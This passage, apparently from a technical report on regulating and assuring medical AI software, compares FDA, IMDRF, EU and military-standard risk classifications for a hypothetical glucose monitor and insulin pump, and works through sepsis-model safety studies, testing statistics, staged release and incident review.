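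The exclusion therefore depends heavily on the human check, which is reasonable if doctors review the reasons for the advice. But the evidence on catch rates suggests that doctors often miss errors even when they have the chance to look, and the maker of a program outside device law may never have to measure how often they do.

### Closed-loop devices and products with several functions

FDA has three device classes. Most class II devices need clearance, so the maker must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Many must also meet "special controls", which are requirements for that type of device. Most class III devices need premarket approval, which requires more evidence.

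Automatic insulin delivery can fall into either of the higher classes. The updated MiniMed 780G is in class III, while SmartAdjust, the Omnipod 5's dosing software, is in class II. FDA created a class II category for interoperable insulin controllers when it authorised the first one in 2019. The special controls for that category include measures to keep treatment safe when the controller loses contact with the sensor or pump.

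Glucose sensors that meet FDA's requirements for working with other devices are also in class II, and so is software that recommends changes to insulin doses. A display, a suggested dose and an automatic controller can therefore all be in the same US class. The class reflects both how dangerous a type of device is and how well FDA thinks it can control that type with known requirements. The makers would have to compare the special controls to see how FDA distinguishes the pump from the display.

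FDA also has guidance from 2023 on closed-loop devices. It covers fallback modes and effects that automation can have on users, such as complacency and loss of skill.

When a product has several functions, FDA reviews the ones that need review and considers how the others could affect them. IMDRF recommends the same approach for functions that are not medical devices. Suppose the phone also has a food diary with no medical purpose. FDA would not need to review how well the diary counts calories, but if a crash in the diary could delay a low-glucose alert, the makers would have to include that risk in the alert's risk analysis.

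This policy suits the diary better than it suits the model, because the diary is a separate function that might interfere with the others, while the model is part of each medical function. The makers would have to show that the model's estimates are good enough for the display, the suggested dose and the pump.

### FDA's two axes

On August 18, 2026, FDA released a discussion paper with a possible way to grade advice and automatic action together. It covers devices that use generative AI. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency as defining generative AI by its ability to produce synthetic content such as text and images. A model that turns a sensor signal into one number would not normally meet that definition, so the discussion paper applies to the glucose device only by analogy.

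FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy, according to the agency's web page for the paper. FDA also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to adopt the paper's ideas.

One axis covers the activity of the software. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists four positions:

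- **Non-directive information**, such as a score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event.
- **Action-directing information**, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
- **Supervised action**, which the software takes under a healthcare professional's supervision.
- **Fully autonomous action**, with no such supervision.

The other axis covers the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Risk rises along both. FDA's examples, as Crowell & Moring and Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) report them, show how far the consequences can differ within one kind of activity:

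| Function | Activity | Consequences of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Information | Low |
| Advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care | Information | High |
| Advice on adjusting basal insulin | Information | High |
| Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Automatic action | Lower than for the stroke treatment |
| Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke | Automatic action | Higher than for the antibiotics |

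Insulin advice can therefore rank higher for consequences than an automatic antibiotic prescription, because a wrong insulin dose can kill within hours, while an unnecessary course of antibiotics usually does much less damage. The prescription ranks higher for activity. Which is riskier overall depends on how much weight FDA gives each axis, and its grid has no published formula for combining them. The 2014 IMDRF grid settles such cases because each cell has a category.

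#### How advice becomes more directive

FDA treats directiveness as a continuum. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), output can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words like "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive.

A chatbot can move from giving information toward directing treatment within a single conversation. Suppose the makers add a chatbot to the phone. It tells the patient that their glucose is 170, then explains correction doses when the patient asks what people usually do about that. By the third answer, it has calculated that 1.5 units of insulin would bring this patient to 110. The patient now has a complete treatment, although no single answer contained an order. FDA is considering whether to assess such software over realistic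 conversations, which would detect this shift better than testing each answer separately.

FDA is also considering functions that tell people when to seek care. Missing an emergency can delay treatment, but sending too many people to hospital causes anxiety and unnecessary care. Eventually, people may stop trusting the advice. The low-glucose alert has the same problem with missed lows and false alarms.

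Hall Render reports that FDA is asking how it should evaluate AI agents that use tools or control other medical devices. If such an agent reads a false glucose value, orders insulin and schedules the next check, the error affects all three steps before anyone reviews the result.

#### The human check appears on both axes

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the paper with ISO 14971. As software acts more independently, people have less chance to catch its errors, so harm becomes more likely. The activity axis therefore resembles probability, and the consequences axis resembles severity.

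The comparison works less well for some of FDA's suggestions. According to Crowell & Moring, the agency may place measurement functions higher on the consequences axis, even when they don't direct anyone to act, because users often cannot verify the result. Innolitics reports a similar possibility for software that patients use. In both cases, only the chance of catching an error has changed, not the harm an uncaught error would cause.

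For the glucose display, the practical result seems right. A patient who sees 170 cannot tell from the screen that the true value is 110, so a bare number deserves more caution than "non-directive" suggests. But it would be clearer to record separately how hard the number is to check. Otherwise, a display that moves up the consequences axis might appear to cause worse injuries when its errors are only harder to notice.

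### Objections to the paper

The comment period ended on October 19, 2026. RAPS's *GenAI*, from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments and widely varying advice. The commenters included patients, healthcare providers and device companies, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

#### Unclear placement and abrupt jumps

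The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the idea of two axes but objects that makers and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device on either. The Chamber represents businesses that would have to meet the requirements, including device makers and AI developers. It wants objective criteria and worked examples from different areas of medicine, because listing factors that do not make advice less directive doesn't explain what makes it directive.

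Careful reviewers could reasonably disagree about how to classify the suggested mealtime dose. It seems to be action-directing information, since the patient must confirm it. However, the patient's tap also makes the pump deliver insulin, so a reviewer could call it supervised action. FDA's description of supervised action refers to supervision by a healthcare professional, while here the patient confirms the dose.

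The Chamber also fears that a small difference in a device's description could lead to very different requirements. Makers might then design devices to avoid stricter requirements instead of reducing risk. For example, they could make an automatic function count as advice by adding a confirmation button that users press without thinking.

These objections are hard to satisfy together. Precise criteria make placement more consistent but create sharper lines for makers to design around. Raising requirements gradually along a continuum creates fewer jumps but leaves reviewers more room to disagree about where a device belongs. Worked examples would help with both problems, particularly pairs of functions on either side of a boundary. Before accepting a confirmation step as grounds for a lower position, FDA could also ask makers for evidence that the step catches errors.

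#### What a position on the grid would mean

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm alert, points out that the grid has no clear relation to device classes I, II and III. FDA suggests that the evidence it requires could depend on a device's risk, but does not specify what evidence each part of the grid would require. The discussion paper also leaves open which functions are medical devices.

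The Chamber would use the grid to guide risk management and evidence. It doesn't want a device's position on the grid to determine its class or review route automatically, and would leave classification to existing law. This would avoid a second classification system, but makers would have to work with two grades that might conflict. For example, an insulin controller could be rated fully autonomous with severe consequences on FDA's grid but remain in class II.

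Answers may take years. Covington notes that FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance came years later. In the meantime, makers learned much about FDA's policy from the devices it authorised.

#### Are patients a greater risk than professionals?

FDA is considering whether software for patients is riskier because patients are less able to judge its output. The Chamber opposes presuming that it is. It argues that how the output leads to action matters more, including how urgent the action is and how qualified any reviewer is. A tool that prepares questions for a future appointment is much less dangerous than one that recommends an immediate change in medication, although patients use both.

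The Chamber is right that the user's job title is a poor measure of risk. In the studies of wrong AI output, pathologists and dermatology physicians caught only about a fifth to a third of the errors. But those studies did not compare professionals with patients, who usually know less about what a normal result looks like. FDA could reasonably start with more caution about patients and relax it when a maker shows that patients catch errors.

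#### Physicians and patient advocates

The American Medical Association (AMA) calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) reports that in June, two months before FDA's paper, the association adopted policies saying that AI should strengthen care without replacing physicians' judgment. Its chief executive, John Whyte, has written about a Utah pilot of autonomous prescribing. Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* quotes his view that patients must be able to trust that these technologies are safe, effective and "subject to meaningful oversight".

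No physician approves a closed-loop pump's doses during the night, and requiring approval every five minutes would make the pump useless. A physician can still choose suitable patients, set limits and review the results. This oversight could catch an estimate that stays too high for weeks, but it would not stop a dangerous error on a single night. A policy of physician oversight therefore needs to specify whether the physician supervises each action or the settings within which the machine acts.

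Some patient advocates have asked for stricter rules by default. According to FDA's record of a November 2024 hearing, Robert Steinbrook of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen argued that some generative AI devices should be presumed to be class III or go through new, more rigorous routes. He also wanted strong monitoring after sale and explanations that patients could understand.

A presumption of class III would protect patients while regulators are still learning how these systems fail. It would also avoid long arguments about whether a chatbot is directive. But it could group a low-risk function with a dangerous one because they use the same technology. UpDoc, for example, uses a language model for conversation while a fixed protocol sets the insulin dose. Regulators would need to let makers rebut the presumption by showing that the model cannot change the treatment and that it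 records the patient's facts correctly.

### The glucose functions under each scheme

The table below classifies the three functions for a patient at home, assuming that the patient uses the display to decide doses. The FDA grid applies only by analogy.

| Scheme | Display | Suggested dose | Automatic pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDRF grid, 2014 | III | III | Outside the grid; IV by analogy |
| IMDRF autonomy, 2025 | Non-autonomous | Non-autonomous | Autonomous |
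| EU class, if sold separately | IIb, under the guidance | IIb with an ordinary pump; III with a closed-loop pump | III |
| US device class | II | II | II or III |
| FDA's two axes, 2026 | Non-directive, high consequences | Action-directing, high consequences | Fully autonomous, severe consequences |

The low-glucose alert is "conditionally autonomous" in IMDRF's terms, so it doesn't fit neatly in the same column as the display. It would probably count as action-directing information on FDA's activity axis, a category that describes false alarms well but is a poor fit for missed alarms.

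The makers cannot assume that a product's class in one market applies in another. Suppose they first sell only the display, in class IIb in Europe and class II in the United States, and later add the pump. In Europe, the combined product moves to class III. In the United States, the pump's controller might stay in class II, but it would have to meet special controls that did not apply to the display.

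## Setting assurance priorities by class

Standards list the development tasks required for each class of function. Those tasks reduce mistakes in the software, but the makers of the glucose device also have to find out how often the trained model is wrong. How much evidence they need depends partly on whether a person can catch the model's errors.

### Tasks for each criticality index

Under MIL-STD-882E, developers combine severity and control category into a software criticality index. *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)* (Smith, 2018) summarises the analysis for each index, and the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities break that analysis down into tasks. The tasks are cumulative, so software with an index of 1 needs every task in the table.

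| Index | What developers must analyse | Examples of tasks that start at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Nothing further | None |
| 4 | Nothing further, but they must run safety-specific tests | Trace safety requirements to hazards and to the design; test each unit; test how the software responds to failures |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | Write requirements for tolerating faults; trace requirements to code; run tests that execute every statement |
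| 2 | Detailed design as well | Separate high-risk code from the rest; review the user interface; test abnormal and invalid inputs |
| 1 | Code as well | Walk through the code in detail; follow every path through a safety function; show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself |

Whatever the index, developers must analyse hazards, keep a record of them, check code against coding standards, and review problem reports and proposed changes for their effect on safety.

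The display has an index of 4, while the pump, the alert and therefore the shared model have an index of 1. Under the table, developers have to review the user interface only at indexes 1 and 2, so the display doesn't require this review, although a confusing screen is one of the main ways a display can cause harm. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities allow a customer and a developer to agree on different levels for a task, so the makers could add the review for the display.

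Smith suggests adding hardware controls or operator checks where possible, because a lower index can save expensive work such as code analysis. The saving is justified only if the check works. In Smith's examples, the software always fails and the operator makes a mistake once in 1,000 times, so 0.1% of software failures lead to an accident. The dermatology physicians described earlier caught only 34% of a language model's errors. With a check like theirs, 66% of failures would get through instead of 0.1%.

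### From class A to class C

Eidel (2022), in *IEC 62304:2006 Mapping of Requirements to Documents*, lists which clauses of IEC 62304 apply to each software safety class. In outline, the work is:

| Class | Work required |
|---|---|
| A | Plan the development; write and check requirements; test the whole system; record versions and known faults; monitor feedback, investigate problems and look for trends |
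| B adds | Design the architecture; divide the software into units, then test the units and how they work together; find out how each item could contribute to a hazard; define and verify risk controls |
| C adds | Plan the standards, methods and tools; identify the segregation needed to control risk; write and check a detailed design for every unit and interface; apply extra acceptance criteria to units |

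Most of the additional work starts at class B. In Eidel's table, 35 clauses apply from class B upwards and six apply only to class C. The second edition may rely more on differences in method. The Johner Institute quotes a design specification in which review methods range from pair programming, where two developers write code together, to formal review at the highest level of rigour.

Neither list sets a required accuracy for a trained model. A neural network runs almost the same code for every input, so a few tests could execute every statement and still show very little about which patients get wrong estimates. A detailed design can describe the network's layers without explaining why it turns one patient's 110 into 170. The makers therefore need separate evidence about the model's errors.

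### How many error-free cases are enough

The probability of harm per decision (h) depends on three quantities:

h = e × (1 − c) × q

Here e is the error rate (the share of decisions in which the output is dangerously wrong), c is the catch rate, and q is the chance that an uncorrected error causes the harm.

Suppose the makers accept at most one serious harm in 100,000 decisions, and one uncorrected error in ten causes such a harm. With direct action nobody catches errors, so c is 0 and the highest acceptable error rate is:

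e = 0.00001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

The makers can test the model on cases with known answers to show that it meets this limit. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3 ÷ e. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it explains the 3/n limit from the medication study. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) state the rule for n above 30 and advise doctors to remember it when a report gives a complication rate of zero.

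| Use of the output | Catch rate | Highest acceptable error rate | Error-free cases for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct action | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Advice, checked as well as in the dermatology study | 0.34 | 1 in 6,600 | About 20,000 |
| Advice | 0.5 | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Advice | 0.9 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

A very good human check reduces the necessary testing by a factor of ten, but a mediocre one reduces it much less. The makers also have to prove the catch rate. To prove a rate of 90%, they have to test the check on 29 realistic errors, and it has to catch all of them.

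A model is likely to pass the test only if its error rate is well below the limit. A model with an error rate of exactly one in 10,000 has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 cases without an error. A model with a tenth of that error rate passes about 74% of the time. If one error does occur, the makers must extend the test to about 47,000 cases, with no second error, to support the same claim.

#### When the calculation fails

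The rule of three assumes that the cases are independent. At 288 estimates a day, a single patient would supply 30,000 cases in 104 days. They would reveal little about other patients, and one faulty sensor could make thousands of them wrong together. Statisticians often adjust for this kind of clustering with the formula:

Effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of cases per patient and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same patient. If 1,000 patients each contribute 30 nights and ρ is 0.1, the 30,000 nights provide only as much information as about 7,700 independent nights.

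The cases also have to represent the patients who will use the device. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, compared an AI system's recommendations with the original treatment of 6,928 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The recommendations were better overall but significantly worse in complex cases. An average over mostly simple cases can hide a weakness like this. If the makers of the glucose device want the same confidence for patients who have just exercised, they need 30,000 error-free cases from that group alone.

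An update that could change the estimates makes the earlier count unreliable. People tend to miss errors in the same difficult cases that mislead the model, so the makers must measure the catch rate on the model's own mistakes. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that choosing a cautious limit for each of the three quantities in the formula makes the combined result more pessimistic than 95% confidence requires. That could distort a comparison between the advisory function, which has an uncertain catch rate, and the automatic function, which has no catch rate.

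The limit must also account for how often the pump makes decisions. The pump can adjust insulin about 105,000 times a year, so one serious harm per 100,000 adjustments would mean roughly one per patient every year. Counting nights makes more sense. At one serious harm per 100,000 nights, 10,000 patients would suffer about 37 a year in total, which might still be too many.

### Two safety studies of sepsis treatment

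Two research teams have worked through the steps from hazard to requirement to a change in the model. Both studied software that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors for sepsis.

The better-known system, the AI Clinician, learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. It sorts each patient into one of 750 states and suggests doses for a four-hour block. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to choose the actions that bring the highest total reward. The reward was positive if the patient survived for 90 days and negative if the patient died.

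#### Four hazardous decisions

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) chose four hazards, which cover giving too much and giving too little of each treatment. They first counted how often human clinicians had made these hazardous decisions when the situation arose.

| Hazardous decision | Clinicians' record |
|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressor for a patient with low blood pressure | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
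| The maximum vasopressor dose for a patient with high blood pressure | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| No fluids for a patient with low blood pressure and signs of low blood volume | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| The maximum fluid dose for a patient who has probably had too much already | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

The safety requirement was that the model avoid these decisions. The original AI Clinician already made significantly fewer of them than the clinicians did, except in the third situation, where the difference could have been due to chance. Festor and colleagues then retrained the model, subtracting 30 points from the reward whenever a decision matched one of the four descriptions.

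Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions, the original model recommended 20,079 and the retrained model 18,929. The retrained model's total is 12% below the clinicians'. (The four separate counts for clinicians add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the published total, so the true reduction may be larger.)

The penalty discouraged hazardous decisions but did not eliminate them. The retrained model still recommended one at about 1 in 52 decision points, roughly 190 times the limit of 1 in 10,000 for direct action in the earlier example. This comparison may overstate the risk, because some decisions that met the definition of hazardous may have been right. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may deliberately keep blood pressure high after some brain haemorrhages, and that the records may include dying patients whose low blood pressure doctors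 chose not to treat.

A conventional program could supplement the penalty. The definitions use measurable values, such as blood pressure and dose, so a fixed rule could block every maximum vasopressor dose for a patient with high blood pressure unless a doctor overrides it. Undertreatment would need a different response, such as an alarm, because blocking a recommendation does not supply the missing treatment.

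#### Sudden changes in dose

In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) examined a different published model and concentrated on one hazard, a sudden change in vasopressor dose. Noradrenaline, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a sharp drop in the dose can quickly cause dangerously low blood pressure. A sharp rise can cause high blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm.

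The team applied SHARD to the whole treatment process and found 19 possible causes, from a kinked line to a poorly designed reward. The main requirement was that sudden changes in the recommended dose should be "close to clinician practice". To meet it, they specified requirements for the model's inputs, reward, training penalty, settings and patient data.

When they tested the original model, it failed the main requirement badly. They made two changes. The first was a new input, the change from the previous dose. The second was an additional penalty during training:

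Penalty = λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

Doses are in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, and λ is the weight on the penalty. A change of up to 0.75 carries no penalty, and above that the penalty grows with the size of the change.

| Source of the doses | Patients with a change above 0.75, out of 2,160 |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 (3%) |
| Original model | 756 (35%) |
| Modified model | 170 (8%) |

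Jia and colleagues consider the requirement met because the modified model reduced the number of these patients by 77.5%. But its rate is still 8%, compared with 3% for the clinicians, and a regulator could reasonably disagree that the two are close. A numerical limit chosen before retraining would have made it clear whether the model met the requirement.

The threshold also misses some large jumps in dose. The model chooses among five dose levels, whose middle values include 0, 0.04 and 0.786. A jump from 0 to 0.786 counts as sudden, but a jump from 0.04 to 0.786, a change of 0.746, does not. When the makers of the glucose device set a threshold, they should check for changes that fall just below it, because a model can satisfy a rule while doing something almost as dangerous as what the rule forbids.

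### What direct control of the infusion pump would require

Neither study would justify letting a sepsis model control an infusion pump. Both used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from Boston covering 2001 to 2012, in which clinicians' doses determined what happened to patients next. If the model controlled the pump, its own doses would determine what happened next. One poor dose could put the patient in a condition that is rare in the records, where the model's next dose might be worse. The developers would need to simulate many consecutive doses, then have the model used under close supervision.

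The AI Clinician's timing is also wrong for a pump, because it gives one suggestion per four-hour block and noradrenaline acts within minutes. A bedside nurse usually adjusts the dose between suggestions, so a pump controller would have to learn or replace those adjustments.

Equipment faults would require further tests. If a kinked line stops the drug from reaching the patient, blood pressure falls and the model raises the dose. When somebody straightens the line, the patient receives the drug at the higher rate. The developers would need to show that the system detects the blockage before it raises the dose. They would also need to test for faulty inputs that a doctor might notice, such as another patient's results or a value in the wrong units.

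Finally, direct control would remove the benefit of doctors' judgment. Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 critical-care physicians six complex treatment decisions. Those who saw simple AI recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. A non-optimal treatment is not necessarily dangerous, but the gap shows how much worse treatment could be if a pump carried out the same recommendations automatically. The developers would have to close this gap by improving the model or by keeping complex cases under a doctor's control.

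### Releasing a model in stages

Developers can collect some of the missing evidence by gradually increasing the model's authority. Each stage exposes patients to a new kind of risk, so developers need evidence about that risk before the stage begins.

| Stage | What happens | Evidence needed before it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The model processes live data, but nobody sees or uses the output | Hazard analysis and good results on recorded data |
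| Advice | A person sees the output and decides what to do | Error rate on live data, and a simulation of how users respond to errors |
| Supervised action | The software acts within tight limits while a person watches and can stop it | Tests of the limits and stop controls, and simulations in which each dose affects the next reading |
| Automatic action | The software acts with nobody watching | An error rate that is acceptable with no human check, and tested safeguards and fallback |

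Silent running is the safest way to find a model's errors on live data. For the glucose device, the makers could compare the hidden estimates with blood measurements taken at planned times, including at night. They would learn how often the model is wrong, but not how patients would react to its advice or how the pump would change glucose patterns.

The makers can study users in a realistic setting before the advice reaches real patients. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient, an experimenter acting as the nurse, and AI recommendations on a screen. Because no real patient is involved, a simulation like this can safely include dangerous advice.

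The first version of the advisory stage can also help measure its own effect. In the workflow proposed by Jia and colleagues, a doctor chooses a dose, then sees the model's recommendation and makes the final decision. The record shows whether the advice changed the doctor's mind and in which direction. Once the team has enough evidence, it can drop the doctor's initial choice and use the model like an ordinary advisory tool.

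At the supervised stage, every intervention should count as a failure of the automatic function. If nurses stop the pump 20 times during 30,000 patient-nights and no patient comes to harm, the automatic function should be judged on up to 20 dangerous errors, not on the absence of harm. Some interventions will have been unnecessary, so clinicians need to review each one. The makers should also decide in advance how many failures would return the device to the previous stage.

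If the makers intend the pump to act automatically, they should develop the model to class C from the start, even if they release in stages, rather than begin with class A work and add the rest later. Jia and colleagues warn that designing first and assessing safety afterwards can lead to expensive rework.

### Monitoring and incident review

Evidence gathered before release becomes less reliable as patients, sensors and habits change. However, serious errors are too rare for a simple count to give early warning. If the normal rate of 1 in 10,000 doubles, the makers would expect two errors instead of one in their next 10,000 checked cases, but they would see two or more about 26% of the time even if the rate had not changed.

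Measurements that vary daily give a faster signal. The makers could track the average gap between the model's estimates and finger-prick results, the share of nights on which the pump reaches its insulin limit, and how often patients check a reading before acting on it. If patients checked less often, the human check would weaken even if the model stayed accurate.

Statistics rarely explain an individual failure. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) propose that hospitals review AI errors and near misses as surgeons review complications and deaths at regular conferences. Reviewers would avoid blame and examine the whole path from the patient's data to the treatment, including the screen, the user and the hospital's procedures.

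Staff detect an event, fill in a standard form, preserve the evidence, review the case with people from several disciplines, and follow up on the corrective action. The form records the input, the output, the safe output the user should have received, and the actual or potential harm. Investigators then add technical details such as the model version and logs. If these are unavailable, reviewers proceed and treat the missing details as a weakness in the hospital's own controls.

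Reviewers classify each case by its trigger, mechanism, effect on care and corrective action. One illustrative case concerns methotrexate, which people with rheumatoid arthritis take once a week. A new patient's records gave no frequency, but her pill bottle said "daily". Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, recommended refilling the daily prescription, which could have killed her if the doctor had agreed.

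| Part of the classification | The methotrexate case |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Incomplete records and a wrong label |
| Mechanism | The model accepted the label and missed a well-known danger |
| Effect on care | A recommendation that could cause severe poisoning |
| Corrective action | A fixed check on how often patients take methotrexate, and review by a pharmacist |

Two clinicians agreed on all 20 classifications across five such cases. This is a weak test because the cases were illustrations and the reviewers' initials match those of two of the paper's authors. Mui and colleagues say the framework still needs testing in practice, and they expect hospitals to miss some events because staff may not realise that AI contributed.

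The framework is for tools that care teams use in health care institutions, so the makers of the glucose device would need to adapt it for patients at home. It could be particularly useful for errors that patients catch, which otherwise are rarely recorded. The makers could fully investigate every near miss involving the pump or the alert, and look for patterns in reports of less serious display errors. Each review should also check whether the event contradicts an assumption behind the function's class. If a patient died after trusting a wrong number on the display, "serious" would no longer be a credible grade for that function.

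Reviewers need enough authority to act on what they find. Mui and colleagues recommend that reviewers be independent of the AI's developers and vendors, report to the hospital's safety or quality committee, and have the power to assign corrective actions. They also want clear rules on when to alert vendors and regulators.

### Severity and volume of use

Ranking functions by severity can direct money away from an advisory function that harms many more people than a higher-ranked one does. Suppose 10,000 patients use the glucose device for a year and each look at the display ten times a day. The figures below are invented. A "moderate harm" is an episode of low blood glucose that leaves the patient unwell for a day.

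| | Pump | Display |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in a year | 3.65 million nights | 36.5 million readings |
| Harm per use | 1 death in 1 million | 1 moderate harm in 50,000 |
| Expected harm in a year | 3.65 deaths | 730 moderate harms |

Which function does more harm depends on how much worse a death is than a moderate harm. If one death counts as 100 moderate harms, the pump's total is 365 and the display's is 730. If a death counts as 1,000, the pump's total rises to 3,650. The totals are equal when a death counts as 200. Classifying by severity avoids this difficult value judgment but leaves out the number of people harmed.

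High volume can also make an advisory function need more testing than an automatic one. Suppose a hospital group accepts one serious harm a year from each function, and one uncorrected error in ten causes such a harm. An automatic function that runs 10,000 times a year can have an error rate of up to 1 in 1,000, which takes 3,000 error-free cases to show. If clinicians see a piece of advice 10 million times a year and catch half of its errors, the error rate must be no more than 1 in 500,000, which takes 1.5 million error-free cases to show. Few manufacturers could run such a test, so reducing the harm an error can do would be more practical, for instance by withholding the most dangerous kinds of recommendation.

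The makers still have good reason to concentrate work before release on rare, severe failures. The display in the example causes about 14 moderate harms a week, so good monitoring could reveal the problem within weeks and the makers could correct it. The pump causes a death about once every hundred days, and investigators may struggle to connect each death to the model. Several patients will have died by the time a pattern is clear. Severity is therefore a sensible guide to how thoroughly to analyse a function before release, while expected total harm is a better guide to where to look for improvements afterwards.

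Every function should also meet a minimum standard, because a function can be wrongly given a low class and then skip the analysis that would reveal the mistake, as happened with MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX. IEC 62304 and MIL-STD-882E both require some work at every level, including a review of how reported problems affect safety.

For the glucose display, a reasonable minimum would also include a user-interface review and a test of how often patients catch wrong readings. Neither is expensive compared with the work on the pump. The makers could also set a level of use at which they must repeat the harm calculation, so that a display designed for a few hundred patients is reviewed again before it reaches a million.
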